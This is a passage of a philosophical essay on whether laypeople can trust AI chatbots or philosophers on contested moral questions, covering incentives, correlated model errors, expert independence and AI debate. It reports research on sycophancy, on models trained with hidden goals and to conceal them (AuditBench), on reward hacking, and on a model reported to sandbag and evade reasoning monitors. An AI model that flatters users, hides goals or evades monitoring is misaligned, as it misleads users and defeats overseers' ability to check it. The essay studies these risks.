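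Without knowing which drugs worked, these researchers could compare people's conclusions with who was paying them. Someone could do the same in philosophy. If philosophers who consult for AI companies denied that digital minds have moral status much more often than other philosophers did, laypeople would have a reason to discount the consultants' opinions. This would not prove bias, since companies might prefer to hire philosophers who already held that view.

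### Where an AI's incentives come from

For a chatbot, which earns no fee and has no licence to lose, an incentive is anything that pulls its answers away from the truth. These incentives have three main sources.

The developer's commercial interest, such as OpenAI's interest in lenient regulation, is the easiest incentive to see. A surgeon's fee goes to the surgeon, but a company's revenue affects its chatbot's answers only if it influences how the company trains or instructs the chatbot. Outsiders can see the commercial interest without knowing whether it has influenced the training or instructions.

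Outsiders can see only part of what training rewarded. They may know that people's ratings shaped a model's answers without knowing the individual ratings or the raters' instructions. But they can measure some of the effects of that training.

Unintended goals that a system acquires in training are the hardest to see. A developer might reward a system for writing programs that pass tests and end up with one that looks for ways to pass without writing good programs. Nobody wrote this goal down, so even the developer has to infer it from the system's behaviour, written reasoning or internal activity.

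### Sycophancy

Commercial interest and training can both encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. People like agreement, so they may rate it highly and come back for more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of their test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported that when the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models disagreed with the forum 51% of the time on average.

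If the forum is right about these cases, a user can estimate how strongly a model's support counts as evidence. Suppose the model also sides with 90% of the people who are in the right. Its support then has a likelihood ratio of 90/51, or about 1.8, much like the surgeon's advice to operate. But while the surgeon's fee always pushes her towards operating, sycophancy pushes a model towards whatever the user already believes, so he would have to be suspicious whenever it agrees with him.

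Few people seem to notice when a model flatters them. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Both groups described their model with words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often. The Decoder reports that the effect remained when the model used a neutral tone and when people were told that an AI had written the response.

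The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of flattery, because the other version told people they were wrong whatever they had done, which an honest adviser would not do. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. But the experiment is a good guide to how people react to answers they cannot check, because the participants could not tell that the researchers had chosen both verdicts before hearing the facts.

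### Looking for a hidden goal

To test whether investigators can find unwanted aims in a model, researchers have deliberately trained models to have hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others deferred to users even when the users were wrong. The researchers then trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

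The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. An investigator who never mentioned Anthropic would not see it. A different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

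Tools that used the models' internal activity helped less. On the versions easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, and tools that used only text did better. On the hardest versions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention two earlier exercises with human investigators. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how training scored answers. In the other, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

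An audit that finds nothing is therefore only modestly reassuring. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a hidden goal, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds none. If the audit would detect such a goal 58% of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it would detect one only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest versions, the chance falls to about 8%. Goals that emerge by accident may be harder to find than these implanted behaviours, though a stronger investigator than Haiku, a small model, might find more.

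Investigators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a fuller OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

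OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, so its admission is credible because, like a surgeon's advice not to operate, it goes against the speaker's interest. OpenAI also reported a new test in which Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This good news calls for more caution, because OpenAI was testing its own product and an outsider cannot tell from the figures whether other tests went less well.

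Several safety experts were more worried about the precedent, according to Fortune (2026). They feared that other companies would extend looped Transformers, the technique Astra uses, until humans could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

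### Whether anyone can answer for an AI

People who rely on an expert can also blame her if she misleads them. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that science depends on this kind of accountability and that AI tools cannot be held accountable.

Scientists cannot check most of their colleagues' work, as with the 99 physicists who wrote a paper that Hardwig discusses. On a widely accepted view, which Koskinen finds convincing, scientists need to trust their colleagues and not just rely on them. A scientist who fakes data betrays the colleagues who used it, whereas a driver whose brakes fail has not been betrayed, because she only relied on them. In this sense, people can trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do.

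Ordinary instruments are compatible with this view, because a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. But the calculations in many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow fully, including the developers. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the results, or for any value judgments built into them, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a tumour. Koskinen considers these systems highly useful and does not tell scientists to stop using them, but she argues that accepted accounts of trust in science cannot explain why it is all right to depend on the systems.

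One reply is that reliability is enough. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if it consistently produces reliable results. Koskinen thinks this describes current practice well but ignores responsibility. Another reply is that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that scientists do not accept a colleague's hidden thought processes as a justification. The colleague has to give reasons that others can inspect, and there may be no such reasons for an AI's result. She therefore does not object to using AI to suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify in other ways.

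Someone who defers to a chatbot on a philosophical question is relying on whatever process led it to its verdict, so Koskinen's worry applies to him. It does not apply to someone who assesses the chatbot's argument, which is open to inspection, and is right to find it convincing.

A court can make a drug company pay for the harm its drug causes, even if scientists do not know exactly how the drug works. Similar rules for AI developers would give them a strong reason to make their AI's medical advice accurate, but only a weak reason to do the same for advice on population ethics, where no court could establish that the advice was wrong. A philosopher also faces no penalty for an honest mistake about population ethics, but she can be held responsible for lying or hiding a payment, and the people who trusted her could blame her.

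### Testing for bias without knowing the answer

Human motives are often hidden too. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that only 20 of 95 trials that compared statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and declared company funding explained the company's role. Six of the 23 reviews of melanoma treatments in *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* had no funding statement. Disclosure forms do not usually ask whether a philosopher defends a theory because she has spent 30 years on it.

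Researchers can examine an AI in ways that no philosopher would tolerate. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Outsiders could ask a chatbot a thousand times whether deleting a digital mind is wrong, telling it half the time that the user works for an AI company and half the time that the user campaigns for AI rights. If its answer changes with the user, something other than the truth is influencing it, and researchers can find this out without knowing the right answer.

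The test would miss a bias that is the same in every conversation. A system that had always been rewarded in training for denying that digital minds matter would give all thousand users the same answer, and so would a system that had correctly worked out that they don't matter. Developers could help by publishing their training aims, since outsiders would then know if a company had told its system what to say about digital minds. But published aims wouldn't reveal a goal that the system acquired in training without anyone intending it.

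Studying a system's internals might reveal even a constant bias, and Sheshadri and colleagues' audits contain a modest example. Some of their models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws, a bias that would suit many AI companies. The investigator discovered this bias in one such model in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in eight of 16 with a tool that picks out concepts active inside the model, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Two tools that used only text succeeded in 15 of 16.

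## Many independent experts who disagree in public

A bias that affects every answer a chatbot gives is easier to notice when sources without that bias give different answers. Similarly, a layperson who wonders whether a philosopher is mistaken can look up what her colleagues think. If they agree with her, he may have more reason to believe her, though how much more depends on how they came to agree.

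### What agreement is worth

Suppose a philosopher has a 60% chance of judging that deleting a certain digital mind is wrong if it is wrong, and a 20% chance if it is not. If she judges it wrong, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a 50% belief to 75%. If a second, equally reliable philosopher independently reaches the same verdict, the chance of both reaching it is 36% if it is true and 4% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is now 9, and the belief should rise to 90%. If he simply copied her, the chances are still 60% and 20%, and his agreement adds no evidence.

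The table gives two further possibilities.

| How the second philosopher works | Chance he agrees with her if she is right | Chance he agrees with her if she is wrong | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 20% | 9 | 90% |
| Copies her | 100% | 100% | 3 | 75% |
| Usually follows her, whether or not she is right | 80% | 80% | 3 | 75% |
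| Checks her reasons and catches some mistakes | 80% | 40% | 6 | 86% |

Goldman uses this reasoning to argue that a layperson should not simply count experts. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better as evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as he is. Goldman's point also covers the third row of the table, where the second philosopher sometimes disagrees with the first, but no more often when the first is wrong than when she is right. The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the layperson has reason to think that this expert might have avoided the first one's mistake. For example, the second expert may have used separate evidence, as another eyewitness would, or examined the first one's reasons critically.

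Most experts are neither copies nor fully independent. Statisticians have a formula for such cases, which treats n partly dependent estimates as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from averaging. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance (the average squared size of its random error) n times smaller than a single estimate's. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because shared errors do not cancel out.

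A hundred experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as about nine independent experts, since 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1) is about 9.2. A hundred near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 count as about one. Recruiting more experts soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million experts count as fewer than ten. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates if all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, but it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts.

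A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Fifty philosophers who all learned a theory from one teacher, with a correlation of 0.9, count as 1.1 independent philosophers, while five with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.6. Goldman says that a layperson who knew roughly how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists, even if they outnumbered the scientists.

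### Followers who choose whom to follow

Many philosophers accept Goldman's view. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, quotes Thomas Kelly's remark that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and Adam Elga calls a similar principle completely uncontroversial. David Coady and Jennifer Lackey reject Goldman's view.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not always true and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster who predicts a cold day. Sensible people who know her record repeat the forecast. They may be unable to forecast the weather themselves but good at recognising who can. Someone who hears them learns that good judges of forecasters trust her, and so has more reason to expect cold.

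Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, applies the argument to climate change. He thinks a layperson should side with the majority of climate scientists even if most of them merely accepted the findings of a few colleagues, because climate scientists know which of their colleagues to believe.

Lackey distinguishes two kinds of follower. A non-autonomous follower believes whatever the source says, as a very young child believes a parent. An autonomous follower considers whether the source is reliable, watches for signs of error, and compares the claim with what she already believes. Lackey argues that an autonomous follower's agreement adds support even if her belief depends completely on the source. She thinks a non-autonomous follower's agreement adds none, but she denies that this supports Goldman's view, because such a follower believes irrationally and so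 was never the other experts' equal.

Barnett replies with a story about people who work out the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on how the bird moves its head, and millions of others use one based on its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions, all careful and rational, say it is male. An onlooker should think the two possibilities equally likely. The millions didn't copy one another, and they may all have discovered the method separately, but their verdicts count as one because anyone who knew the first could have predicted the rest.

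Barnett therefore tests for dependence by asking whether someone should have expected the agreement in advance. This test also explains Lackey's cases. A follower's decision to trust a source supports her answer if nobody knew beforehand whether he would judge her reliable. If everyone already knew that he trusted her, his agreement on a particular question adds no further support.

All four philosophers give no weight to blind copying, so their dispute is narrower than it seems. Coady and Lackey are right that people's choice of whom to follow can be evidence, but only if they choose well. Climate scientists can judge their colleagues partly by their results. But on whether a digital mind has moral status, a philosopher's admirers may choose her because they already like her conclusion. Coady also denies that there can be moral experts, so his view gives little help to anyone counting moral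 philosophers. He says that morality is too "vast and amorphous" for anyone to know much more about it than most people do. Alexandra objects that the same reasoning would rule out experts in history and geography.

Barnett's test is also the right one for AI. A million conversations with one chatbot are like a million people using the strut method, so nobody should be impressed that it gives everyone the same answer. Chatbots from different companies do not copy one another's answers when they respond, but they may still use much the same method if similar training gave them similar ways of answering.

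### How often language models make the same mistake

Researchers can test whether models make the same mistakes by using questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

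More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study by Goel and others that reached the same conclusion. These results suggest that better models will not provide more independent opinions.

The finding may partly reflect which questions strong models get wrong. They get the easy ones right, so their remaining errors may fall on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or on questions where the official answer is mistaken and the models' shared "error" is correct. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to allow for tempting answers by comparing each pair of models' agreement with the agreement expected from the other models' answers to the same question.

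*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to an estimated 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model, whereas independent errors would have made it right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent errors would give.

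Kohli found similar results on two more sets of questions, where the best single model beat the panel. The comparable effective numbers for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. Since Kohli counted any answer that differed from the human majority's as an error, some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Other studies have also found that AI models share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges of product data counted as about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helps but does not make the judges independent. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions,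 but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so together the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap between models and humans may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a surprising event makes every forecaster err in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research.

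Many of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies was about philosophy. The closest evidence on ethics comes from Machidon and colleagues, who found that leading models chose much the same moral principles for the same cases and agreed with one another more than people did. Kohli and Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that different models give very similar answers to open-ended and creative tasks. If that is true of essays on population ethics, someone who consults three chatbots may get much the same opinion from all of them.

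### What philosophers share

Human philosophers are not independent either. They read many of the same books, train in a small number of departments, and publish in journals whose editors and referees have a similar education. Fashions can spread among them through what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy others' choices instead of relying on their own information. A graduate student who doubts a theory may notice that everyone she admires accepts it, decide she must be missing something, and accept it too, so the next student sees one more supporter.

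The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could treat experts as independent unless there was some reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same person or group. He also thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for outsiders to detect than one expert's financial interest, because the other experts they might consult share the bias. Horvath and Wiegmann found framing effects in both philosophers and laypeople, and consulting more philosophers would not remove that kind of error.

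If the correlation between philosophers' errors were 0.3, the top of the range that Spiro gives for human forecasters, a thousand philosophers would count as about three independent ones. Nobody knows the true figure, because measuring it requires knowing when philosophers err. So any human advantage over AI cannot rest on the number of philosophers.

The value of consulting many philosophers depends on how different they are from one another. Philosophers have come from rival religious traditions, opposed political movements and distant centuries, so someone who wanted to know whether a moral view was merely a modern prejudice could read people who did not share it. Chatbots are trained on these authors too, but developers then train them all to satisfy present-day users and raters. Philosophers also gain a reputation by showing that other philosophers are wrong, which gives each of them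 a reason to look for errors the rest have missed. Their sharp disagreement suggests that they are not all copying one source.

Widespread use of AI could reduce this variety if philosophers tested their ideas on the same few chatbots. Spiro looked for a similar effect among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so it gives little reassurance about other people.

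### Disagreement as a warning

When philosophers disagree in public, others can learn from their objections. Logical positivism, which once had many distinguished supporters, held that a statement is meaningful only if experience could verify it or it is true by definition. Critics pointed out that this claim itself seems to meet neither condition. A layperson can understand that objection but might never have thought of it.

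Laypeople can also learn from disagreement that a question is open. A minister who hears one philosopher confidently defend totalism can find equally qualified philosophers who reject it, and so see that the first philosopher's confidence does not settle the matter. A chatbot can pass on this warning, because people can check which philosophers hold which views. But it has no disagreement to report on a question that philosophers have not yet debated. If every leading chatbot gave the same answer to a new question about digital minds, users might mistake this for expert consensus.

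Public disagreement makes philosophers safer to consult than a single AI, but it is also a reason not to defer to any one of them. If roughly a third of philosophers accept each of three rival theories, and at most one of the theories is true, a layperson who defers to a randomly chosen philosopher has at best about a one in three chance of believing the true one. He can improve his chances only if he can tell which philosophers are more reliable.

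Some philosophers think that disagreement should also lower the experts' own confidence. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the "equal weight view". On this view, someone who disagrees with an adviser she would have expected to be as likely as herself to be right about the question should give the adviser's opinion as much weight as her own. This seems right when two friends of equal ability get different answers to the same sum. In ethics, the view appears to require nearly everyone to give up their opinions on controversial questions, since there are intelligent, well-informed people on every side.

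Elga imagines Ann and Beth, friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about many connected questions, such as whether people have souls and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these connected questions, so even before considering abortion she does not regard Beth as equally likely to be right about it. Elga concludes that the equal weight view does not require Ann to move halfway towards Beth. Disagreements about arithmetic are different, because friends can agree on how reliable each of them is without first agreeing about anything controversial.

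Elga's answer lets people keep their moral opinions, but it also means that the more thoroughly two people disagree, the less either has to listen to the other, even if one of them is badly mistaken about all the connected questions. Someone raised to believe in slavery could use the same reasoning to dismiss an abolitionist.

A layperson with no settled views on the connected questions cannot dismiss the totalists for being wrong about them, since he does not know whether they are. For him, a divided profession remains a reason for doubt. If he does have settled views, and trusts the philosophers or AIs that share them, he is doing what Nguyen warned about, and his advisers will repeat his mistakes.

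### Trusting AIs where they converge

Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several different AIs to do philosophy and treating agreement among them as evidence of truth. If the systems were discovering the truth, he says, they should arrive at the same answers, so people could trust them only on the questions where they agreed. He would also compare different methods, such as the plan in which AIs grade their successors and the one he credits to Shulman, and trust the conclusions that several methods support. He suggests combining the views of the best-performing superintelligences so that one system's peculiarities would not decide the future.

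Trusting an answer because several AIs agree on it resembles what the philosopher Robert Hudson calls a convergence argument, as when scientists become more confident in a phenomenon because different kinds of experiment detect it. Such arguments are persuasive when it would be a remarkable coincidence for the experiments to go wrong in the same way. But AIs could agree because of their shared training, even if the answer is false.

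The chance that AIs share an error limits how much their agreement can support a claim. Suppose a group of AIs all endorse totalism, and there is a one-in-five chance that they would all have done so even if it were false, because of something their training had in common. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then at most 5, because the chance that they would all endorse totalism if it were true cannot exceed 100%. This could raise a belief in totalism from 50% to at most 83%, no matter how many AIs there were. Reaching 99% from the same starting point would require the chance of a shared error to be about 1% or less.

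Current models do not seem close to this even on simple questions about sentences, where Kohli's nine models were wrong 9% of the time when they agreed. 91% confidence might be enough for a decision people can reverse, but it is much less comforting for the lasting decisions Bentham's Bulldog has in mind. Nobody can measure the rate of shared error on population ethics, so people would have to guess it from other subjects.

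Developers could try to make their systems more independent. If an AI arrived at totalism without having read anything about population ethics, that would be better evidence for totalism than if it had read the standard arguments. Different companies could use different texts and raters, and systems might start from different rules of reasoning, as in Shulman's plan. This last step matters most if Barnett is right that the chicken-sexers' verdicts counted as one because they shared a method.

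But the plans would tend to reduce the differences between AIs. If the same panel of philosophers grades every AI, each may learn what that panel admires, much as the guru's followers learn from him. Choosing the AIs that do best on the same tests of mathematics and forecasting may also select for similar ways of thinking, which would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models are more alike. Developers could have to choose between the most capable AIs and the most independent ones.

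Agreement between AIs and humans is also weak evidence, because the AIs may have learned their opinions from humans. Barnett imagines a student who tosses a coin to decide which of two good classmates to copy. He is as reliable as they are, but anyone who has already seen both classmates' answers learns nothing from his. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats an opinion it learned from philosophers adds no evidence for someone who already knows what those philosophers think. Spiro found that human forecasters were already biased before ChatGPT's release on much the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models inherited the bias, though the comparison covered only five topics.

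Disagreement among AIs is easier to interpret than agreement. If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however similar their training was. Asking several is therefore worthwhile even if they are not independent and their agreement proves little. A user should first check that the answers do not differ only because of how the question was worded, since a change in wording alone can reverse a model's answer.

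### AIs that argue against each other

Another proposal is debate, in which one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judges which has the better case. As with Omar, a capable opponent should make false claims harder to defend. In the Colombian law test, at least one model usually had the right answer, but a majority vote often picked a wrong one. In a debate, the model with the right answer could point to the relevant statute, and the judge could read it.

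The debaters do not need independent opinions and could even be two copies of one system, told to defend opposite sides. But the critic must be able to see the flaw and have been rewarded for exposing it instead of going along with its opponent. Suppose a critic never finds a convincing flaw in a true answer but finds one in half of all false answers. True answers are then twice as likely as false ones to survive criticism, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the critic finds flaws in only a tenth of false answers because it shares the other AI's blind spots, the ratio is about 1.1, and the judge learns almost nothing from an answer's survival.

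So debate can work between AIs that are similar in most respects, but not if both take the same mistake for granted. If developers had trained a system to assume that software cannot suffer, two copies could argue at length about deleting digital minds without either questioning that assumption. An AI from another company might question it, and a human philosopher who had spent years defending the opposite view almost certainly would.

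The judge must also be independent of the experts. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given. It often overrated models from its own company the most. An AI judge could also accept a bad argument because it shares the argument's false premise.

Goldman suggests judging who knows more by how well each side answers the other. This does not work for two copies of one AI, because they know the same things. If one wins, its side must have been easier to defend, perhaps because it was true or perhaps because the judge already found it attractive. Researchers could estimate how often the true side wins by running debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. On population ethics, however, the judge would be no better able than Omar's listener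 to tell which alleged flaws are real.
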